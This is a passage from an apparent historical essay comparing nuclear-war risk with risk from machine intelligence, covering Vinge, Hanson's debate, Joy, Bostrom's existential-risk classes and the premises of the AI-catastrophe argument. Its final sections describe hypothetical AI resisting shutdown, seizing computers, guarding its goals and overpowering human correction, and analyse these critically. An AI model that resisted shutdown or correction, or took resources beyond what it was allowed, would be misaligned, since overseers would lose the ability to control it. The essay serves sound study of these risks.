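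The nuclear record therefore supports Vinge's doubts about a permanent ban, but not his claim that a law would achieve nothing. A twenty-year delay would give people time to prepare. Vinge thought preparation might matter because people would set the "initial conditions" for the Singularity, as a small disturbance starts an avalanche.

Vinge's reasoning about competition is also in tension with his view that the machine would not be anyone's tool. If it would not be, the country that won the race would gain nothing by it. Governments that believed this would have a strong reason to stop, much as deterrence gives them a reason not to launch missiles. Vinge could answer that every step before the last brings an advantage, and that nobody would know which step was the last. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

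### Thirteen replies

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, hoping to have it examined more closely than usual. Thirteen did so, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Those invited included Good, who did not comment.

In his own comment, Hanson disputed the claim that smarter minds would make progress ever faster. He argued that the easiest improvements come first, and that computers had made engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up the improvement of computer chips. A single gain in intelligence might therefore raise output once without a lasting increase in the rate of growth.

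In the email debate that followed, Finney (1998) answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power for their effect to show, and that progress might speed up once they greatly outnumbered brains. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, output might double about every two years. The economy would then grow 32-fold in a decade, which is very fast by historical standards but much slower than the transformation within months or even days that Vinge had described.

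Max More, a philosopher who shared Vinge's hopes for technology, thought human-level AI was likely but doubted the leap beyond it. He argued that very fast minds would still have to wait for experimental results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and institutions. He expected a surge of progress over years or decades. His objection is stronger for physical work, such as building factories, than for work a machine can do entirely in software.

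Several of the thirteen objected most to the claim that the future would be unknowable. Bostrom pointed out that if this were true, nobody could have a reason to steer towards a good outcome, because nobody could tell what any action would lead to. He thought people could predict a good deal from the goals of whoever or whatever was in charge. Hanson argued that humans, unlike goldfish, can understand abstract explanations, so the gap between superhumans and humans need not resemble the one between humans and goldfish. Finney noted that even insects predict humans well enough for their own purposes, since butterflies avoid us and lice and cockroaches live off us successfully.

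In his replies, Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable but said he found Hanson's more "level-headed" view increasingly plausible. He restated his position, saying that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring advances "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. These claims are weaker than that of an opaque wall across the future, and easier to defend. Hanson decided that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and he gave up trying to focus the debate on Vinge's analysis.

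The novelist David Brin thought the means of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. He considered a singularity very likely, partly because he found the alternative too awful to accept. That gave him a reason to hope for a singularity, but it was not evidence that one was coming. Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager, called the Singularity both good and inevitable. Vinge admitted that he found this appealing, but warned that successful ideologies had often made both claims, whether or not they were true.

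Vinge agreed with Brin that self-destruction was "quite a plausible scenario". He feared that the 1990s might be only a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available. In his reply to Sandberg, he combined the nuclear threat with the threat from superhuman intelligence. He described two states, each with a military programme to build a superhuman intellect and each believing that whoever finishes first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, until in the last hours both take enormous risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. The danger in this scenario comes from superpower rivalry as well as from the machine, and it exists even if neither side puts a computer in charge of its missiles.

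### The likeliest non-catastrophe

From 2005 onwards, Vinge usually described the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, though people who quote his 1993 paper often present him as expecting it above all else. In a talk to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) called it "the most likely of the non-disasters". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Vinge (2007) called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future" and marked this as an important note for anyone reading his slides out of context. The foundation's summary of the talk nevertheless omits the qualification and reports that he thought the Singularity the most likely outcome. Someone who thought nuclear war more probable than the Singularity could accept Vinge's wording but would have to reject the summary's.

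In the talk, Vinge described three futures that might follow if programmers never learned to use powerful hardware properly. In "A Return to MADness", environmental pressures push nations back into nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" they launch their missiles. According to the summary, humanity falls back to the Stone Age and slowly dies out. In "The Golden Age", population settles at about three billion and education spreads. "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge considered the most probable of the three, is a long cycle of disasters and recoveries. He thought self-sufficient settlements in space were the best hope for long-term survival.

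Vinge was sceptical of both Schell's book and the original nuclear winter study. His fear of nuclear war came more from how people planned for it. He argued that strategists kept raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable, while very clever people with vast resources worked to make sure the weapons could do even more. He knew of no other threat in which human ingenuity was "so explicitly aimed at our own destruction".

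Vinge worried less about the machines. According to the summary, he did not believe AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup that could work without a network. A questioner asked how long the machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain. "About four hours," Vinge replied. He was probably joking, but his answer exposes a gap in his argument, since he gave no reason why greater intelligence should bring that wisdom.

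In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview from about the same time, Vinge called nuclear war between states "the most likely existential threat" and put it first on his list of things that might prevent the Singularity. He thought governments would find it very hard to block the Singularity except by blowing up the world. *A Finite Future* (2011), a review of one of his novels, quotes his later forecast that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, "barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war".

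By then many writers treated nuclear war as a danger of the past. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guterl (2012) wrote that the end of the Cold War "took the potency out of this Armageddon scenario", and that the technologies now causing some of the biggest problems were commercial. A few weeks later the website Edge published its contributors' answers on what people should worry about. In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) chose war between great powers, especially under a doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

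Vinge accepted that nobody would benefit from a nuclear war and that both superpowers had sincerely wanted to avoid it. But the twentieth century was the only test so far, and he thought humanity had survived it more by luck than by wisdom. Political quarrels build up over years, as they did before the First World War, while automated systems act faster than any person can respond. He recommended studying how unintended wars begin, including how small allies draw in large ones, and resisting anyone who presented mutual assured destruction as safe. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 support his worry about speed, although people had time to check them.

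Vinge ranked threats by multiplying their likelihood by their destructiveness, and he put war under MAD first. He gave no figures, and the ranking depends on how one measures destructiveness. If there is a one in ten chance of a war that kills half of humanity, and a one in a hundred chance of another disaster that kills everyone, the war scores five times as high when counting deaths. But Parfit thought the loss of all future generations makes extinction far worse. Someone who agrees might count extinction as more than ten times as bad as losing half the population, and would then put the other disaster first.

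The essay does not name the Singularity. In its last sentence, Vinge wrote that if people could avoid blowing themselves up, they would have time to create things whose benefits were "(worrisomely!) beyond imagination".

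## 1986 to 2005: machine intelligence becomes a separate existential risk

In 1986 Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny replicating machines that could end life on Earth without a nuclear war. Over the next two decades a small group of engineers and philosophers argued about these machines and about intelligent ones. By 2002 "badly programmed superintelligence" had its own entry on a list of ways the world could end, two places below nuclear war.

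### Drexler's replicators

Drexler expected engineers to build "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would put atoms in place one at a time. An assembler could make almost anything, including another assembler. He imagined one that copied itself in a thousand seconds. Its copies would do the same, so there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of materials first.

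*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. Drexler himself compared it with nuclear weapons, writing that devastating the Earth with bombs would take a great deal of special hardware and rare isotopes, but a single speck made of common elements might be enough to destroy all life.

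Bacteria can double every twenty minutes, but they have not overrun the planet because they run short of food and other organisms eat them. Gray goo would have to be far better than living things at finding energy and raw materials. Nobody has built an assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that it was impossible. Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for nanotechnology, and its members later began to discourage self-replicating designs. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post by one member, reports that Ray Kurzweil thought this change was largely political. Kurzweil believed that people would still need replicators to defend themselves against hostile ones.

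### Moravec's successors

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted robots as intelligent as people within about fifty years. He thought of them as our descendants and expected us to make way for them, as parents do for their children.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot* that explains how this might happen. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this to South America's marsupials, most of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He thought governments could protect people, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries.

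In Moravec's account, people could die out without any machine malfunctioning or hating them. They would survive only as long as governments were strong enough to collect the taxes. The marsupials are weaker evidence than Moravec supposed, since many palaeontologists now think South America's marsupial predators were already dying out before the northern predators arrived.

Whether Moravec's future would be a catastrophe depends on whether the robots count as humanity's heirs. Good had suggested in 1970 that a society of unconscious machines would have no value. If the robots were conscious and lived well, someone who cared about intelligent life in general might agree with Moravec, but the people who could no longer afford to live probably would not.

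### Leslie's survey

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie listed both nuclear war and intelligent machines as dangers to humanity in *The End of the World* (1996). *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, reproduces his list of dangers that people already recognised, which begins with nuclear war. Leslie also listed dangers that people had not recognised. Writing in Times Higher Education that year, he put grey goo two or three centuries in the future and thought full-sized computers were a greater threat than miniature ones. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) lists "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable" as a possible cause of extinction, although Moravec had hoped for this outcome.

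Joy reports that Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more. Leslie also defended the doomsday argument, which he took from the physicist Brandon Carter. The argument is that we should be reluctant to believe we are among the very earliest humans.

Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity ends soon, the final total might be 200 billion, and if it survives, two trillion. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives would have a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion in the first case, and a one in twenty chance in the second. Finding ourselves among the first 100 billion is therefore ten times as likely if humanity ends soon. Someone who initially put the chance of humanity ending soon at 5 per cent should raise it to about 34 per cent.

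The argument depends on whether we may treat ourselves as a random sample of all humans, including those not yet born. Bostrom thought it might be sound in theory but did not apply to our situation. Even if it does apply, it raises the probability of every kind of early extinction by the same factor, so it cannot show whether nuclear war or machine intelligence is the greater danger.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

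Transhumanists of the 1990s argued about these ideas on the Extropians mailing list, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was a regular contributor. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Major Technologies*, quotes a message in which Yudkowsky called nanotechnology far more destructive than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought countries could develop it with less visible warning and would gain more by striking first. He wrote that "MAD won't work" because nuclear powers that felt threatened might attack before their rivals were ready.

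Billy Brown replied that the outcome depended on how fast the technology developed. If engineers could automate design before they built the first assembler, the leading country would have a few weeks to become unbeatable, and he expected a short arms race and then a war. If automated design and the assembler arrived together in primitive form, governments would have time to adjust.

Fear of such a war gave Yudkowsky a reason to hurry. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote at seventeen, he wanted people to create a greater intelligence as soon as possible. He saw no need to design its goals. He reasoned that if some things are objectively right, a mind far more intelligent than ours would discover them and act accordingly, and if nothing is, it doesn't matter what the machine does.

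Both halves of the bet are faulty. A mind might work out what people mean by "right" without wanting to do it. And even if no objective morality exists, people still care whether they live or die, so the machine's behaviour matters to them.

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring AI about sooner. He soon began working on how to give a machine moral goals, at first only as a contingency plan in case there was no objective morality for it to discover. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he argued that designers would have to build in concern for humans. By his later account, it took him another year or two to admit that the original plan had been a mistake. He was persuaded by the argument that intelligence does not bring good goals with it, which philosophers and AI researchers later developed in much more detail.

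### Joy's warning

Bill Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist when *Wired* published his essay in April 2000. His unease began in 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and read part of Kurzweil's next book. He was especially disturbed by a passage predicting that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until society became too complex to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Butler had made much the same point about dependence on machines in 1863.

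Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable. Governments did the work in their own laboratories, mostly for military purposes. The newer technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and companies were developing them for profit. Joy concluded that small groups or even individuals would be able to cause disasters by accident or on purpose, and he called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

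Joy thought replication made the danger worse. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot can become many. He also thought there might be less warning than in 1945, because a breakthrough in self-replication could come suddenly, whereas the Manhattan Project had to take a large and difficult last step before anyone knew that a bomb would work. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day. He thought that would be enough power to build an intelligent robot, and that a robot able to copy itself would be only a small step further.

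The case is strongest for genetic engineering, since viruses already copy themselves and need only a host. It is weakest for robots, because a robot would have needed mines, smelters and a chip factory to copy itself in 2000, and an individual could not have hidden any of these.

Joy rejected the idea of building defences. Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles had been unworkable, and Drexler's proposed shield of protective nanomachines might attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. Joy thought the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", or giving up certain kinds of research. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the convention of 1972. The United States had realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy for others to copy.

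The secret Soviet programme made this an unlucky example. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be hard to monitor. Nuclear tests leave radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work fairly well. Inspectors of nanotechnology or robotics, however, would have to examine companies' secrets. Joy hoped that new protections for intellectual property, and scientists willing to report violations, would make such inspections possible.

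### Brown and Duguid reply

In mid-April, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists had predicted the apocalypse. Neither happened. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed nuclear power to a crawl, and in 2000 consumers were already doing the same to genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid argued that Joy had overlooked all this because he looked at technology in isolation from society.

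They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the others easy. Nobody had worked out how to get from computer simulations of nanomachines to real ones. Robots could not learn "in any significant way", and no computer had the common sense or language of a five-year-old.

They were right about nanotechnology, which has moved much more slowly than Joy expected. Their remarks on learning have aged badly, since programs that learn from vast amounts of text now write and converse fluently. Their nuclear example is also incomplete, because society restrained power stations, which were large, visible and needed licences, but did not stop the nuclear arms race.

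Brown and Duguid still thanked Joy for the warning. They thought that earlier prophets had helped to prevent the disasters they foresaw by raising the alarm. One was Thomas Malthus, who had predicted two centuries earlier that population growth would lead to starvation. The claim is doubtful in his case, because better farming did more than his warnings to feed people. If warnings can prevent disasters, predictions of disaster are also hard to judge, because a warning that works will look like a false alarm.

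### Bostrom's classification

In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom grouped these dangers under the name "existential risks." He classified risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and defined an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal. By contrast, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinner ozone layer is global but endurable.

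Bostrom called the 1945 bomb test the first existential risk that humans had created, even though the atmosphere could not have caught fire. He counted something as a risk if the knowledge available at the time gave a reasonable chance of a terrible outcome, because people have to act on what they know. On this view, Oppenheimer was right to take Teller's question seriously in 1942, and Bethe's calculation reduced the risk even though the physics stayed the same.

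Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a crunch, humans survive but never become "posthuman", meaning much more intelligent and longer-lived than we are.
- In a shriek, posthumans exist, but their world contains only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable.
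- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything that we value.

He ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. He argued that the climate after a nuclear war was hard to predict, that future arms races might produce even larger arsenals, and that survivors living in Stone Age conditions might later die out. The third risk was that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. Its inclusion shows how permissive his rule about knowledge was, because the only evidence for this risk was his own philosophical argument.

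Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He imagined people asking a machine to solve a mathematical problem and mistakenly making this task its highest goal. The machine then converts the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2001 work for further analysis. He thought a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, as in films, was extremely unlikely.

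The ranking understates both dangers, because each also appears in another class. A nuclear war could lead to a crunch if it left survivors without the easily mined coal and oil they would need to rebuild. A shriek would result if a superintelligence with faulty goals took over without causing extinction, or if a small group chose the first superintelligence's goals to suit themselves.

Bostrom argued that people cannot manage any of these risks by trial and error, since "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Nobody could study a war that ended civilisation and use the lessons to prevent another. A superintelligence might prevent anyone from correcting its first serious mistake. His argument is right about the final disaster but neglects smaller ones. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and NORAD moved its testing away from the live warning system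 after the false alarm of 1979. AI developers can also learn from weak systems, as long as the lessons still hold for much stronger ones.

Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation.

Bostrom's advice differed sharply from Joy's. If humanity gave up the key technologies for ever, it would never become posthuman, which by his definition would itself be an existential disaster. He recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He counted superintelligence among those to speed up, because people would have to face its dangers eventually, and once they had it, it could help with the others. Good had opened his 1965 paper with a similar hope. Bostrom's reasoning works only if extra time would not make superintelligence much safer, for example by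 letting researchers learn how to give it the right goals.

Bostrom also accepted preventive force as a last resort. He wrote that a country that insisted on developing uncontrolled nanotechnology would endanger the world more than one "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions". But attacking a nuclear-armed country might start a nuclear war, the second risk on his list.

### Rees and Kurzweil

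In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees brought Joy's fear of small groups to a wide readership. According to an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he judged that "the odds are no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation on Earth would get through the century without a severe setback. His estimate does not conflict with Leslie's 30 per cent, which was for extinction within five hundred years.

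Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the best-known optimistic account. Scott Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) summarises Kurzweil's forecast that by about 2045 people will be able to upload their brains to computers and escape death. Kurzweil based his dates on long exponential trends, such as transistor density and the cost of reading DNA. He knew that every such trend eventually flattens, but expected these to continue until they reached physical limits.

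Kurzweil's odds were not very different, despite his optimism. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a 45 per cent chance that it will not. Kurzweil stood out for his confidence that defences would keep up with new dangers, whereas Bostrom thought a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to build than an effective defence against it.

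Aaronson, a computer scientist, thought Kurzweil too hopeful about progress. He saw human achievements as fragile and pointed out that people could now ruin the whole planet and leave nobody to start again. He guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia, an estimate that already looks far too long. He also doubted that people could never understand superhuman minds, and this objection has lasted better. Any ordinary computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so he thought people might follow the history of such minds in "extreme slow motion".

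Commenting on Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky found Kurzweil's future too normal, since self-improving AI only continues the existing trend and people still buy technology in shops. He also distrusted exact dates, because flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away, or impossible, when they were only five years away.

### How the two threats differ

Joy's claim that individuals could cause the new disasters only partly fits AI. In 2026 a few companies make the leading systems, using data centres that cost billions of dollars. Their work is closer in scale to the Manhattan Project than to that of a lone bomber. But a trained system is a file that its makers can publish or a thief can copy, and running it costs far less than creating it. A copy is therefore much more useful to an individual than a bomb design would be without uranium.

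Materials therefore matter more than Joy expected. Only a handful of factories can make the most advanced chips, and governments can restrict their sale. The main difference from uranium is that the chips have many civilian uses. Highly enriched uranium has few, so inspectors who find it have a reason to ask questions, whereas rows of computer chips might be used to train a dangerous system or to recommend films.

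Replication separates the two threats more clearly, at least for software. A bomb's chain reaction ends in about a millionth of a second, while a program can keep copying itself as long as it can find computers to run the copies. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread to several thousand machines on the early internet within about a day, though it did little except slow them down. An advanced AI system needs much more powerful hardware, which limits where a copy could run. Drexler's arithmetic also does not apply to a machine that cannot make its own chips.

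The physicist Mark Gubrud, whose analysis Yudkowsky praised in 1999, made the most careful argument about deterrence. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, and that factories able to copy themselves, or run by advanced AI without people, would undo it. If two rivals can each double their forces every month, one that starts three months early will have eight times as many weapons, so both have reason to start first and then to strike before the gap closes. An eightfold advantage in nuclear weapons is worth much less, because a few surviving submarines can still destroy the attacker's cities.

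Gubrud's argument works only if the new weapons can find and disable nuclear weapons. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a strong deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and so far they have. The danger he described comes from states whose machines obey them. A machine pursuing its own goals raises the separate problem of what anyone could threaten it with.

For anyone who accepts Bostrom's definition, the most important difference between the two threats is the number of survivors. Models of nuclear winter leave some countries able to feed themselves, whereas a superintelligence that needed the Earth's matter, or expected people to interfere, could go after any survivors. Not every bad outcome of machine intelligence would kill everyone, since Moravec's humans might live comfortably on taxes for a long while. The evidence is also unequal. Scientists can test parts of the nuclear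 case against real fires, volcanoes and explosions. For machine intelligence, Bostrom imagined a programming mistake that would lead a machine to kill everyone, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so".

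## 2005 to 2014: the argument for catastrophe, premise by premise

Good's argument ends with machines far more intelligent than people, but it does not follow that those machines would do harm. A philosophy blog post, *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), treats these as separate claims, the explosion thesis and the unfriendliness thesis. Between 2005 and 2014, a few writers worked out the steps that might lead from the first to the second.

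Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and much of this work took place there. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, reports that one room at the institute was named after Stanislav Petrov. Another was named after Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who talked his captain out of a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis. Bostrom brought the steps together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller. Written as a list, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

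1. People can build AI of human level.
2. AI that reaches human level can soon become far more intelligent.
3. A highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, including goals that leave no room for people.
4. Almost any goal gives such a machine reasons to keep running, protect its goals and gather resources.
5. The first such machine could become more powerful than all its rivals together.
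6. Therefore, if the first such machine has the wrong goals, people may never get a second chance.

The conclusion is only that disaster is possible. Anyone who thinks it is likely needs the further premise that the builders of the first such machine will probably fail to give it good goals.

### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI is possible. First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Some philosophers disagree. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds can do things no machine can, and John Searle argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might understand nothing. Chalmers replied to Searle that a machine with superhuman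 behaviour would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Programs that write software and prove theorems have since made the premise harder to deny.

Whether human-level AI leads to superintelligence depends partly on how people build it. Chalmers pointed out that ordinary reproduction already creates human intelligence, but parents cannot refine the method to get geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately would have the same limitation. Engineers can go further with machine learning, because they can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

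The argument then rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection of this kind. He replied that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing relied on earlier mathematicians and on engineers, so the comparison exaggerates how much his extra ability achieved.

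Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the problem as one of returns on investment, and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of fission decay. If all of them had emerged at once, the same average would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Fermi understood the physics well enough to keep the reaction in the slow range. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence that AI would behave the same way.

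His evidence came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so improving a brain does not seem to become exponentially harder. People have also built science and industry without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do both to itself. The argument from evolution assumes that what was easy for natural selection is also easy for engineers, which is as doubtful here as in Good's reasoning about lizards.

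The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a detailed case against the premise. *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the claim that artificial agents will recursively improve themselves, and that their general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad argues that ideas usually get harder to find. He cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, steady gains in performance have required exponential increases in computing power.

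Bloom's estimate undermines one of Bostrom's illustrations. Bostrom imagined a machine that doubles in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant human effort, which he thought was broadly in line with past progress. Once the machine did much of the work of improving itself, its capacity would grow a thousandfold within another eighteen months. But past progress took rapidly growing effort, so improvement was getting harder, whereas in Bostrom's example it gets easier.

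The same estimate still allows for an explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If machines did the research, and each doubling made them more than 15 per cent more productive, progress would still speed up. That is not a high threshold, but machines might fall short of it if running experiments or building factories slowed them down.

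The point about chess also depends on the scale. Under the usual rating system, a program that gains 400 points can expect to score about ten times as much as its earlier version when the two play. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers admitted that his own argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes Hanson's view that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Chalmers had tried to restate the argument without using the word "intelligence". His version needs only one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, though he regarded the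 strength of such links as an open question. A machine might become a superb programmer and still be poor at politics or war, which would matter a great deal if it had to overcome human opposition.

Brundage also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI might run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. Bengio suggested this could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having larger brains than humans. The comparison is weak evidence, since a large body needs a large brain to run it, but Bengio's main point was that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

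### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the next premise the orthogonality thesis. He pictured intelligence and final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake, as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes. He argued that, with minor exceptions, any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi.

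People find this hard to believe, and Bostrom explained why with an example from a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky. The covers of old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the mind of whoever is looking at her. Someone who assumes that any intelligent machine would value kindness may be making the same mistake.

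The main philosophical objection comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be moral. Chalmers pointed out that if Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". David Hume, by contrast, held that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain.

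Bostrom tried to avoid the dispute by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrated the difference between this skill and rationality with a man invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for his suffering to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, even if moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan extremely well without grasping them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. One of his examples was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which would need unlimited computing power and would maximise whatever reward its designer specified.

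These arguments show what is possible, but they don't show what engineers are likely to build. Bostrom thought bad goals were likely, partly because simple goals are easier to program. A programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines, but nobody can define human welfare that way. This reasoning made sense if people were going to write the goals themselves, but today's developers train a system on vast amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they prefer. Such training is unlikely to produce a machine devoted entirely to pi. But developers cannot simply look inside the system to see which goals it has learned, much as Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

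Bostrom also argued that goals which sound good can have terrible results. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. He said a superintelligent machine would know that nobody wanted this, but would have no reason to care unless doing what people meant was itself one of its goals. Wiener's imaginary war machine had a similar fault, because its rules rewarded destroying bases and left out the cities. Modern systems are trained to follow the intention behind an instruction, which makes crude misunderstandings less likely. It is harder to show that a system will keep following that intention when another course would score better.

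### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

A strange goal does not by itself make a machine dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the next step in 2008. He wrote in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained the idea using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

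A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this. It also has a reason to take over other computers, because more computing power would help it win, and to improve its own program, because it would then play better in every future game. It would resist any change to its goals, since it would win fewer games if its goal were no longer to win at chess. Omohundro predicted that, without careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

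Omohundro based this on a theorem about rational choice. If someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, they could keep paying to move from one city to the next and never end up better off. An agent that avoids all such traps behaves as if it had assigned a number to every outcome and were trying to make the average as high as possible. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove their own inconsistencies until they behaved like this.

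Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. He listed survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. His version is more cautious than Omohundro's. An agent that never meets anyone trying to exploit its inconsistencies may have little reason to remove them. An agent may also change its goals deliberately, for example so that others can trust it to keep promises. Survival may not matter to a machine if a copy with the same goals can carry on.

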